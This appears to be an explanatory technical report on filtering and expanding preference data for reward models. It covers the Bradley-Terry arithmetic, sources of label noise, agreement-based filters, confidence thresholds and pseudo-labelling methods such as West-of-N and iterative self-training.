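# Filtering and expanding preference data with a trained reward model

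## Preference pairs, reward models and wrong labels

Consistency filtering cleans the data from which language models learn what people want. Developers first train a reward model, a program that scores answers numerically, on a small set of comparisons whose labels they trust. They then run it on a much larger set of doubtful comparisons and keep those in which the answer labelled as better also gets the higher score. Developers use the method late in building a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and they want that text to be useful and safe.

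Preference data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. The answer marked as better is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example prompt about Schrödinger's cat. One answer correctly explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The other is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", which makes it false. A correct label marks the first as chosen, but a rater who has never studied physics might well pick either.

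Developers usually build a reward model by copying a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*. The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model replaces human raters in this process, the language model also learns the reward model's mistakes. A reward model can also be used without any further training, in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Finally, a reward model can label data by scoring two answers and marking the higher-scoring one as better. Consistency filtering relies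 on this use.

### Scores, margins and the training loss

A score becomes a prediction about human preference through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

p = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score for an answer to it, and p is the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. The margin is the difference between the two answers' scores. The function σ turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, −log p, over all the pairs.

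If the margin is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so p is 1/1.22, or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With a margin of zero, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With a margin of −1.5, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, so p drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change neither p nor the loss, and a single score means little on its own.

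Liu, Yao and colleagues ran a public reward model on the cat example. The correct answer scored 4.48 and the false one 4.47. With that margin of 0.01, the formula gives a p of 0.50, no better than chance. A longer version of the false answer, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, which is higher than the correct answer and changes the margin to −0.18.

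The same arithmetic explains why wrong labels do damage. Suppose a half-trained model correctly scores one answer 1.5 points above the other, but the label is swapped. The margin measured against that label is −1.5. Each pair affects the scores during training in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.82 for the mislabelled pair and 0.18 for a correctly labelled pair with the same score gap. At that point in training, a wrong label therefore has more than four times the effect of a right one.

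### Testing a reward model

Researchers test reward models on pairs whose labels they have checked, and count how often the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50% right. RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 such pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Its Chat Hard category has 456 pairs with trick questions and subtly different answers, many of them written to fool LLM judges (language models prompted to pick the better of two answers). The leading open model in the paper's ranking scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

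RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores answers on their substance or their style. GPT-4o, a strong language model, wrote most of the answers, which limits how far differences in the writer's general quality can reveal the correct one. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style at the easy level, both answers have the same style at the normal level, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style at the hard level. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that a leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% at the hard level, which is worse than guessing.

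### Who writes the labels

The preference labels in the large open datasets come from people, LLM judges and rules. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 each contain about ten thousand pairs, and several people rated every pair. In UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated answers from various models. Rules work where a machine can check the answer. The mathematics and programming parts of RM-Bench pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, chosen from several generated for each problem. Mathematical results were compared with known solutions, and code was run through automatic tests. Older test sets often use a rule that is easier to apply, taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse from a weak one. Liu, Yao and colleagues object that a reward model can pass such a test by recognising the strong model's style.

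Each source of labels makes its own kinds of errors. People tire, stop reading, or lack the knowledge that the question demands. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score answers out of 100, they found 683 cases of one person rating two nearly identical items, and the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of them (19.9%). One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%. This overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it differed in meaning and deserved different scores. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, about 29% of the ratings still differed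 by more than 15 points. In both datasets people score single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task.

Using LLM judges avoids annotator fatigue, but their labels are no more accurate than people's. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took a set of pairs that people had verified with search engines and other tools, and relabelled it using quicker methods. LLM judges working alone matched the verified label on 75% of the pairs with an objective answer and 63% of the subjective ones. People working without language models reached 81% and 76%. Quick labels from either source therefore disagree with careful ones on roughly a fifth or more of such pairs. The researchers also noticed that language models had strong biases as judges, which differed from model to model.

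Some pairs hardly have a right label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe conversations in which the user asks something vague and both answers request clarification in slightly different words, so the label is close to arbitrary. On other pairs, people disagree for good reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which the published datasets had merged into one label per pair. Leaving aside cases in which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of disagreements examined by hand, the most common cause was how long an answer should be (38% and 44% of cases, with more than one cause possible). Factual errors and similar defects played a part in only 14% and 24%.

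These labels record one defensible taste and drop another, so calling them all wrong would be a stretch. But a reward model trained on them does not learn that either answer could reasonably be preferred. Zhang and colleagues ran a strong public reward model on MultiPref and measured the average probability it gave to whichever answer it scored higher. The average was 0.84 where the raters agreed on a winner and still 0.76 where most of them had declared a tie. Disagreement also limits the accuracy that can be measured. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling at between 60% and 70% on older test sets that consist of raters' unverified choices.

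### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise rates for five well-known datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags suspicious labels by comparing each label with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
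| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The share of flagged labels varies widely across datasets, and no person confirmed that the flagged labels were wrong. A classifier guessing between two options would contradict about half of all labels, so the figure for SHP may reflect how unpredictable its labels are as much as how many are mistaken. The low figures can understate the number of wrong labels because of the kind of error involved.

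### Random and systematic errors

A tired rater who clicks without reading makes random errors. They can fall on any pair, in either direction, and the next rater will not repeat them. A rater who cannot tell superposition from entanglement, and so picks the longer answer, makes a systematic error because they will do the same whenever a pair depends on that distinction.

Pan and colleagues write the expected training loss as a weighted sum. If a label has probability ρ of being wrong, the loss against the true label has weight 1 − ρ and the loss against the wrong label has weight ρ. For a preference pair under the Bradley-Terry model, this sum is smallest when p, the probability the model assigns to the better answer, equals 1 − ρ. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, scattered evenly over the data, the model learns a p of 0.8, which is a margin of about 1.4. That probability is too low,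 but the model still ranks the two answers correctly, and more data of the same quality will make the estimate steadier. The ranking reverses only where ρ exceeds one half.

Systematic errors can push ρ past that mark on some pairs without changing the overall error rate. For example, if the longer answer is better in four out of five pairs, a judge that always prefers the longer answer mislabels a fifth of them, as before. But ρ is zero on the pairs where the longer answer is better and one on the pairs where the shorter answer is better. The reward model learns the wrong order on the second group, and more labels from the same judge reinforce the error.

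In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reward model tolerates random label errors. They used HelpSteer2, whose labels follow a seven-step scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, and replaced a share of the labels with random draws from that scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. It fell to near chance (53.2%) only when every label was random. A second test, called "systematic shift", moved each affected label one step up or down with equal probability. These shifts have no overall direction, so the nearly flat results (80.8% to 84.6%) are not evidence that reward models withstand a consistent bias.

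A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) compares the two kinds of error. Each answer is a list of 20 numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them with weights w*. A noisy annotator compares the true rewards of two answers with random noise added. A biased teacher makes no random errors but scores answers with the weights w* + μv, where v is a fixed direction and μ sets the strength of the bias. More of the teacher's labels are wrong as μ grows, and a quarter are wrong when μv is as long as w* and perpendicular to it. The labels are still consistent with one another, and a reward model can fit all of them.

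A low flag rate doesn't show that a dataset has few wrong labels, because a classifier can learn a consistent bias in the labels and then fail to flag the errors that bias causes. UltraFeedback's labels come from one language model, so they could contain many systematic errors even though only 6% were flagged.

Careless human raters can also bias the combined result in one direction, even when each person's errors look random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

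### Few careful labels, many doubtful ones

Careful labelling is slow and expensive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their annotators to search the web for questions of fact, run the code in programming answers, and take responsibility for the final judgment whatever tools they used. The researchers began with about 80,000 pairs that they considered high quality. They also had a pool of 40 million pairs gathered from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the data contained prompts or answers written by language models. Every pair in the pool already had a label of some sort, but checking them all by hand would take some 670,000 hours at one minute a pair.

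## Keeping the pairs on which label and model agree

A reward model can check a pool of that size without any human time, because each pair needs only two scores and a subtraction. The filter keeps a pair if p, the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice, is greater than 0.5, so any positive margin is enough. Developers can require a higher p, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 in their main filter and kept the labels of pairs above it without another check.

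Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the label marks the wrong answer, 398, as chosen. If the reward model gives 398 a score of 0.6 and the correct answer, 408, a score of 2.1, the margin is −1.5 and p is 0.18, so the filter drops the pair. If the label had marked 408 as chosen, the margin would be 1.5 and p would be 0.82, so the filter would keep the pair.

The rule does worse on the Schrödinger's cat answers, where the longer, false answer outscored the correct one by 0.18. If a physicist labels this pair and picks the correct answer, the margin is −0.18 and p is 0.46, so the filter discards a correct label. If a rater who knows no physics picks the longer answer, the margin is 0.18 and p is 0.54, so the filter keeps the wrong label.

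The test is informative only for pairs the reward model did not train on. A model can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, and will then agree with nearly all of them. Training on a small curated set and filtering a separate pool avoids this problem if the developers remove any pairs that are in both.

### Other meanings of "consistency"

The same literature uses "consistency" for more than agreement between a label and a model's ranking. Researchers also call an LLM judge self-consistent if it returns the same verdict when they sample it repeatedly or swap the order of the two answers. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues randomise the order and pool repeated verdicts, within each judge and then across judges. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both checks. The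 reward models in this report pass them automatically because they score each answer separately and always give the same input the same score.

Consistency can also mean that harmless changes to the input don't change the output. RM-Bench tests for this with answers written at different style levels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that a reward model with 70 billion parameters ranked 92.1% of the pairs correctly when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and 54.0% when the wrong answer had it. Such a model could still agree with most labels in a pool if the raters also favored headings and lists.

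Preference labels from different raters can easily form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which is inconsistent in decision theory. A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A also scores above C. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which label and score agree therefore drops at least one label from every cycle, though not necessarily the mistaken one.

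### Why agreement is evidence

Let a be the probability that a label is right and m the probability that the reward model ranks the pair correctly. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to fail on a mislabelled pair than on any other. A pair has only two possible labels, so label and model agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

kept share = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

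accuracy of kept labels = am / (am + (1 − a)(1 − m))

Take a = 0.75, which is how often unaided LLM judges matched the verified label on objective pairs, and m = 0.80. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter then does the following:

| | Model ranks correctly | Model ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 600 kept | 150 dropped |
| Label wrong | 200 dropped | 50 kept |

The filter keeps 650 pairs (65%), and 600 of those (92%) have the right label. The kept labels are more accurate than either the original labels or the model's own rankings. But the filter also drops 150 correctly labeled pairs, which make up 43% of the pairs it drops.

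The same result is easier to see in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a label is right are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. Agreement with the model multiplies those odds by m/(1 − m), which is 4 when m = 0.80, so they rise to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Any model that beats chance therefore improves the accuracy of the kept labels, even if the model is less accurate than the original labels. With m = 0.60, the odds rise from 3 to 4.5, and 82% of the kept labels are right. With m = 0.50, the filter discards half the pool without making the kept labels more accurate.

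Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, build on the same intuition, that classifiers which agree are more likely to be correct. They also point out that the pattern of agreement would be the same if every classifier's error rate e became 1 − e and every true answer flipped. In the example above, labels that are right 25% of the time and a model that is right 20% of the time would also agree on 65% of pairs, but only 8% of the kept labels would be right. Platanios and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. Developers with human-verified pairs can measure m on those pairs instead of relying on this assumption.

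### Shared errors

The 92% depends on independence. A shared error is a pair on which the label and the filtering model are wrong in the same way, and the filter keeps every one of them. Let e now stand for the share of all pairs with a shared error. At least one of the two is wrong on (1 − a) + (1 − m) − e of the pairs, so both are right on the rest, a + m − 1 + e. Adding the shared errors gives the kept share:

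kept share = a + m − 1 + 2e

accuracy of kept labels = (a + m − 1 + e) / (a + m − 1 + 2e)

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives the same relation for a classifier and an ensemble of models used to check it. If the label's and the model's errors are independent, e is (1 − a)(1 − m), or 5% in the running example. The table keeps a at 0.75 and m at 0.80 and changes only e.

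| Shared errors | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right | Wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% (independent) | 65% | 92% | 80% |
| 15% | 85% | 82% | 40% |
| 20% (the maximum) | 95% | 79% | 20% |

Filtering therefore helps more when the label and the model are rarely wrong on the same pair, and two models with the same measured accuracy can differ greatly as filters. Keeping a large share of the pairs doesn't mean a filter works well, since the filter in this table that keeps the most pairs lowers the share of wrong labels the least.

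The formula also implies that filtering cannot lower the average accuracy of the labels if most of them are right and the model is at least as accurate as they are. A less accurate model can lower it. If m = 0.70 and the model agrees with the wrong label on every mislabelled pair, the filter keeps 95% of the pool, but label accuracy falls from 75% to 74% because every pair it drops had a correct label.

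The model's errors are unlikely to be truly independent of the raters' errors, even when the two have no bias in common, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that in the easy half of the pool, 95% of the labels are right and the model is never wrong. In the hard half, 55% of the labels are right and the model is right 60% of the time. Overall, the labels are still 75% accurate and the model 80%, and the errors are independent within each half. But all of the model's errors and nine tenths of the wrong labels fall in the hard half, so e rises from 5% to 9% and the accuracy of the kept labels drops to 88%. The filter also favors easy pairs, which make up about 65% of those kept.

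A bias shared by the labels and the reward model raises e further. If the labels in the pool come from a judge that favours long answers, and the reward model was trained on labels with the same bias, both will be wrong on pairs whose better answer is short. The filter keeps those wrong labels because the model agrees with them, and they can influence the next model trained on the filtered data.

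Platanios and colleagues note that most earlier methods for estimating accuracy without verified answers assumed independence or something similarly strong, including methods for assessing medical tests when no definitive diagnosis exists. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in an earlier paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, relaxed this assumption by using the agreement rates among several classifiers, and came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on two datasets. A filter with one label per pair and one reward model has only one agreement rate from which to estimate three unknowns, a, m and e. No amount of unverified data can separate them, so someone has to check a sample of the kept pairs by hand.

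Published comparisons often lack such a check. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data and judged each by the language model trained on the cleaned data. They concede that without verified labels they could not measure how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it mistook for bad.

### Earlier filters for mislabelled data

Keeping only the examples on which label and classifier agree long predates reward models. In 1972 Wilson used this idea to clean data for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar known case. He kept only the examples whose labels matched the prediction from their three nearest neighbours. Brodley and Friedl describe Wilson's method in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) and extend the idea to any set of learning algorithms.

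They had no small, trusted set to start from, so they trained the filter on the noisy data itself. They split the data into four parts, trained classifiers on three and applied them to the fourth, rotating the parts until every example had predictions from classifiers that had not seen it. A classifier voted against a label if it predicted a different one. They used these votes to remove suspect examples, then trained a final classifier on the rest.

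Brodley and Friedl used three algorithms and compared two voting rules. A majority filter removes an example if more than half the classifiers reject its label. A consensus filter removes it only if all of them do. One of their five datasets consisted of satellite measurements of vegetation with labels such as "grassland" and "wooded grassland". They swapped labels at random between classes that experts tend to confuse, and counted what each filter did with the swapped labels. With a 20% chance of a swap within those classes, which corrupted 14% of the training labels, they obtained these results:

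| Filter | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy of the final nearest-neighbour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| One algorithm | 24% | 24% | 82.4% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |

Consensus voting discards few correct labels but keeps many wrong ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend it where data is scarce, and majority voting where data is plentiful, because losing a good example then does less harm than keeping a mislabeled one. A pool of 40 million preference pairs is plentiful, so their advice favors majority voting. The experiment overstates how well all the filters work, because it swaps labels at random, regardless of which examples the classifiers find difficult. Brodley and Friedl show that if all the classifiers miss the same wrong labels, a majority vote is no better at catching them than a single classifier.

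Yeh and Li had six public reward models vote on preference pairs, and compared removing the pairs that a majority rejected with removing only those that all six rejected. They trained a language model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Majority voting raised the average score on all four datasets they tried. Unanimity raised it on HH-RLHF and lowered it on the other three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 with majority voting and 3.3 with unanimity. A drop that large is hard to attribute to the labels, since majority voting also removes every pair that unanimity removes. An unstable training run may explain more of it.

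Six reward models may also provide fewer than six independent votes. Yeh and Li picked their committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Confident learning, the method behind the Cleanlab program, refines the agreement rule for data with many classes. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019; journal version 2021) gives each class its own threshold, because a classifier may be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. The threshold is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the class on examples labelled with it. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, a picture labelled "fox" counts as a mislabelled dog only when the classifier gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.8.

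They compared this with the plain rule, which removes any example whose label differs from the most probable class. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with some labels deliberately corrupted. With 20% of the labels wrong, a classifier trained on the uncleaned data reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 89.6% after the plain rule and 91.1% after the class thresholds. With 40% wrong, the figures were 60.2%, 83.9% and 86.7%, so the plain rule produced most of the gain in both cases. With 70% wrong, accuracy was 27.0% without cleaning and only 31.5% and 32.4% with it, because the classifiers doing the cleaning had learned from the same bad labels. Training the filter on a curated set is meant to avoid this problem.

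Class thresholds are of little use for preference pairs. The two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and if the order of the answers is random, there is no reason to expect a model to be more confident about one than the other. Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. For preference pairs, this assumption excludes the systematic errors that label and model are likely to share.

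All these rules can discard labels that are correct but unusual. Northcutt and colleagues found that their filter flagged sarcastic Amazon reviews. One customer gave an album a single star with the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", and the classifier classified the review as positive. They also checked a random sample of 500 flagged labels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Only 58% had a real problem, counting pictures of several objects for which more than one label would be right.

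### When careful people split evenly

The arithmetic so far assumes that every pair has a right label. But careful readers might split evenly between two accurate answers to a prompt, one concise and one detailed. The label then depends on which reader happened to see the pair. If the reward model scores the detailed answer higher, the filter keeps the pair when that reader preferred detail and drops it otherwise. Agreement shows only that one reader's preference matched the model's ranking, not that the detailed answer is better, because an equally careful reader could have chosen the concise one.

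Across 1,000 such pairs, about 500 labels would favour the concise answer and 500 the detailed one. A model that always scores detail higher would keep the second 500 and remove the rest, so the filtered data would show unanimous support for detailed answers even though people were evenly split. Ideally the model would give these pairs a p close to 0.5, which would flag the disagreement. But the reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested stayed confident even on ties.

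Raters can also split evenly because a pair is difficult, as when half of them miss a subtle bug in a program. Such a pair does have a right label. If a is 0.5, m is 0.8, and the errors are independent, 80% of the kept labels are right. That is better than the raters' 50% but only equal to the model's own accuracy, so the raters' labels have added no accuracy.

Brodley and Friedl tested the majority filter on records of Australian bush fires, which people had graded by severity. Even before they added any wrong labels, the filter kept an average of only 49 of the 972 days with a fire in the training data, while it kept most of the days without one. They suspected that the grades were too subjective, or the weather measurements too uninformative, for any classifier to reproduce the grades. Either problem would make the filter discard records as if they were mislabelled.

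Pairs in which both answers are bad cause similar trouble. Yeh and Li examined HH-RLHF pairs on which an LLM judge and their committee of reward models disagreed. When both answers suggested something harmful, the judge still had to pick one, so it matched the label and kept the pair about half the time. They argue that a committee is more likely to remove such pairs because its votes are mixed, but mixed votes alone would make removal less likely. If six models each voted by coin toss, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. If the committee did remove more of these pairs, its members must have tended to vote the same way.

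Liu, Zeng and colleagues record how objective and controversial each pair is when they prepare it for annotation, but the agreement test uses only the two scores, so it applies the same way to controversial pairs as to others.

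## Confidence thresholds and labels written by the model itself

Developers can also label a pool of pairs using only a reward model's scores, ignoring any existing labels. Researchers call these labels pseudo-labels, and they call it self-training when a model learns from pseudo-labels that it or an earlier version of it wrote. Unlike consistency filtering, pseudo-labelling also works on unlabelled pairs.

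Pseudo-labels depend on the model alone, so they lack the evidence that an existing label provides. In the running example, 92% of the labels that pass the filter are right, but pseudo-labels for the same pool would be right only 80% of the time. A pseudo-label is as reliable as a label that passed the filter only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.92.

### Why a model learns little from all of its own labels

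Suppose a model scores 408 above 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, with a margin of 1.5. The pseudo-label marks 408 as chosen, the model's probability p that 408 is better is 0.82, and training widens the margin with a gradient proportional to 1 − p, or 0.18. If the model had scored 398 above 408 by the same margin, training would widen that margin just as strongly. Because every pseudo-label agrees with the model's ranking, training on all pairs widens the existing margins even where the ranking is wrong. If developers used the probability 0.82 as the training target instead of a hard label, the model's output would already match it and training would change nothing.

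In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on half of the available human comparisons agreed with 70.9% of held-out human labels. They then generated two summaries for each of many other posts, used a model trained on the same comparisons to label every pair, and added those pairs to the training data. Agreement fell to 70.2%.

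A confidence threshold keeps a pseudo-label only if the model gives it at least a certain probability. For a Bradley-Terry model, this means the reward margin must be at least 0.41 for a threshold of 0.6, 1.39 for 0.8, 2.20 for 0.9 and 4.60 for 0.99. The threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate if the model is right more often when it is more confident. In the earlier pool of easy and hard pairs, the model ranked all the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly. If only the easy pairs pass the threshold, every remaining pseudo-label is correct.

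The model already ranks those pairs correctly, so training on them can only help through features they share with the pairs left out. For example, a few human labels might teach a model to give low scores to solutions with a wrong final result. Many of the pool's confident pairs will contain such solutions, along with the faulty steps that led to the wrong result. Training on these pairs can lower the scores of the faulty steps too, which helps the model rank unfinished solutions.

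A threshold of 0.8 guarantees 80% accuracy only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the pairs it gives a probability of 0.8, and likewise for other probabilities. An overconfident model lets through too many wrong labels, and an underconfident one discards too many pairs it labeled correctly. A model that stays confident on pairs with no clear winner, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, would also let many of them past a moderate threshold.

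### Semi-supervised reward modelling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, combined pseudo-labels and a threshold in an early procedure for reward models:

1. Train a model on the small labelled set.
2. Start a new training set that contains only the labelled pairs.
3. For each unlabelled pair, take the answer that the current model considers more likely to be better as the pseudo-label.
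4. Add the pair to the new training set if the probability of that label is at least 0.8.
5. Train on the enlarged set, then return to step 2 with the resulting model.

Each round rebuilds the training set, so the procedure can drop a pair it accepted earlier or reverse its pseudo-label. The published algorithm continues training the previous round's model, but in the experiments He et al. restarted every round from the original language model, because repeated passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting. With these restarts, an early mistake could affect later rounds only through the pseudo-labels.

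Their two larger models read both answers together and output "A" or "B", and the probability of that letter is used as the confidence. The researchers merged eight public datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP, into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Llama3-8B trained on one sixteenth of the labels (43,750), and the smaller Gemma-2B trained on a quarter (175,000). The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench and the share of training pairs that had pseudo-labels.

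| Training data | Llama3-8B accuracy | Pseudo-labelled share | Gemma-2B accuracy | Pseudo-labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled subset only | 68.8% | 0% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 54.0% | 55.3% | 43.5% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 85.0% | 62.2% | 56.9% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 87.6% | 62.5% | 56.5% |
| All labels | 86.2% | 0% | 65.8% | 0% |

Three rounds closed 88% of the gap to full labelling for Llama3-8B and 76% for Gemma-2B. The Llama3-8B result is less striking because the same model reached 83.7% with a quarter of the labels and no pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels therefore helped about as much as increasing the real labels from one sixteenth to a quarter, and adding the remaining three quarters gained only 2.5 points. He and colleagues say they started Llama3-8B from one sixteenth because a quarter left too little room for improvement.

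Gemma-2B's reasoning accuracy fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round and rose to 68.1% in the second, while its Chat Hard score ended slightly below where it began. With swings that large, small differences between rounds mean little. He and colleagues also tested PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters already trained to compare answers. Its score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% over three rounds of pseudo-labels, without new human labels.

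To check calibration, He and colleagues compared Gemma-2B's probabilities with the hidden labels. After training on the labelled quarter, the model was underconfident, with most of its probabilities close to 0.5. After three rounds, the probabilities had moved away from 0.5 and matched the observed frequencies more closely. They conclude that the model had not simply become more confident in wrong answers. But training a model on its own labels raises its confidence whether or not the labels are right, which improves calibration if the model starts out underconfident and would worsen it if the model were overconfident.

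### What a threshold removes from noisy labels

Developers can also apply a confidence threshold to pairs that already have labels, without checking whether the labels match the model's scores. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, isolated the effect of such a filter. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They then generated pairs of answers with a smaller language model and labelled them with three kinds of simulated noise, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong.

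The first kind of noise flips each label with the same probability. The second labels the better answer as chosen with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the true margin and γ sets the amount of noise. The third adds random noise to each answer's score before comparing the two. In the second and third kinds, most errors fall on close pairs. On the summarization task, γ = 0.9 made a fifth of the labels wrong. At that setting, a pair with a true margin of 0.2 is mislabeled 44% of the time, and a pair with a margin of 3 is mislabeled 3% of the time.

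The filter kept a pair if the 11-billion-parameter model gave either answer a probability above the threshold. It did not check whether the model's preferred answer matched the label, which would have exposed every error. Gao and colleagues then trained language models on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but consistently improved the trained models under both kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs.

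The filter did not help with uniform flips, because pairs with a large margin were as likely to be mislabeled as pairs with a small one. The share of wrong labels therefore stayed the same at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, so few pairs remained that the trained models got worse under all three kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues chose not to replace the discarded pairs, since collecting new ones is often too expensive.

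Consistency filtering works better on uniform flips, because the reward model usually still scores the better answer higher when the label on a clear pair is flipped. Requiring p ≥ 0.8 for the labelled answer removes most of these flipped labels, along with the close pairs. However, Gao and colleagues used true scores, which no real filter has, and none of their simulated labellers had a consistent bias. Such a bias can also put wrong labels on clear pairs, and a reward model that shares it can give the worse answer a high probability.

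Removing close pairs can also discard useful information. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that filtering human labels by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues cite this result and suggest two causes. Filtering leaves a smaller dataset, and it removes human labels on close pairs, which can contain information the model could not have inferred. A pseudo-label on the same pair only repeats the model's prediction.

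### Generating pairs with a clear winner

West-of-N avoids losing data by generating pairs on which the preference model is likely to be confident. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and a preference model trained on existing labels picks the best and the worst, which become the chosen and rejected answers of a new pair. The name combines "best of N" and "worst of N". Pace and colleagues used N = 64 and picked the two answers with an elimination tournament instead of comparing all 2,016 possible pairs.

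They tested several ways of adding pseudo-labelled pairs to half of the human labels for Reddit summaries. For each post, the reward model selected one of 64 summaries, and a separate judge model compared it with a single ordinary summary. The win rate in the table is the share of posts for which the judge chose the reward model's selection.

| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Win rate |
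|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random answers per prompt | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best of 64 and a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Across their datasets, Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, and sometimes more. More accurate pseudo-labels explain only part of this gain. The new answers come from the language model whose output the reward model will later score, so the training data resembles the task. The preference model that produced the pseudo-labels also takes both answers as input together, and it matched 72.5% of the human labels, more than the reward model did before training on the pseudo-labels. After that training, the reward model reached the preference model's accuracy on this dataset but did not exceed it.

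The paper also proves a bound on label errors. Suppose the preference model's probability is always within ε of the true one, and some pair of possible answers has a certain winner. As N grows, the chance that a West-of-N label is right approaches a value of at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% if ε is 0.1. The bound includes 2ε because the model can overrate the pair it selects and underrate the clearest pair, each by up to ε. The assumption is demanding because it covers every pair, and choosing the extremes among many answers tends to select those the model misjudges badly. Pace and colleagues looked for this effect and found none up to N = 64.

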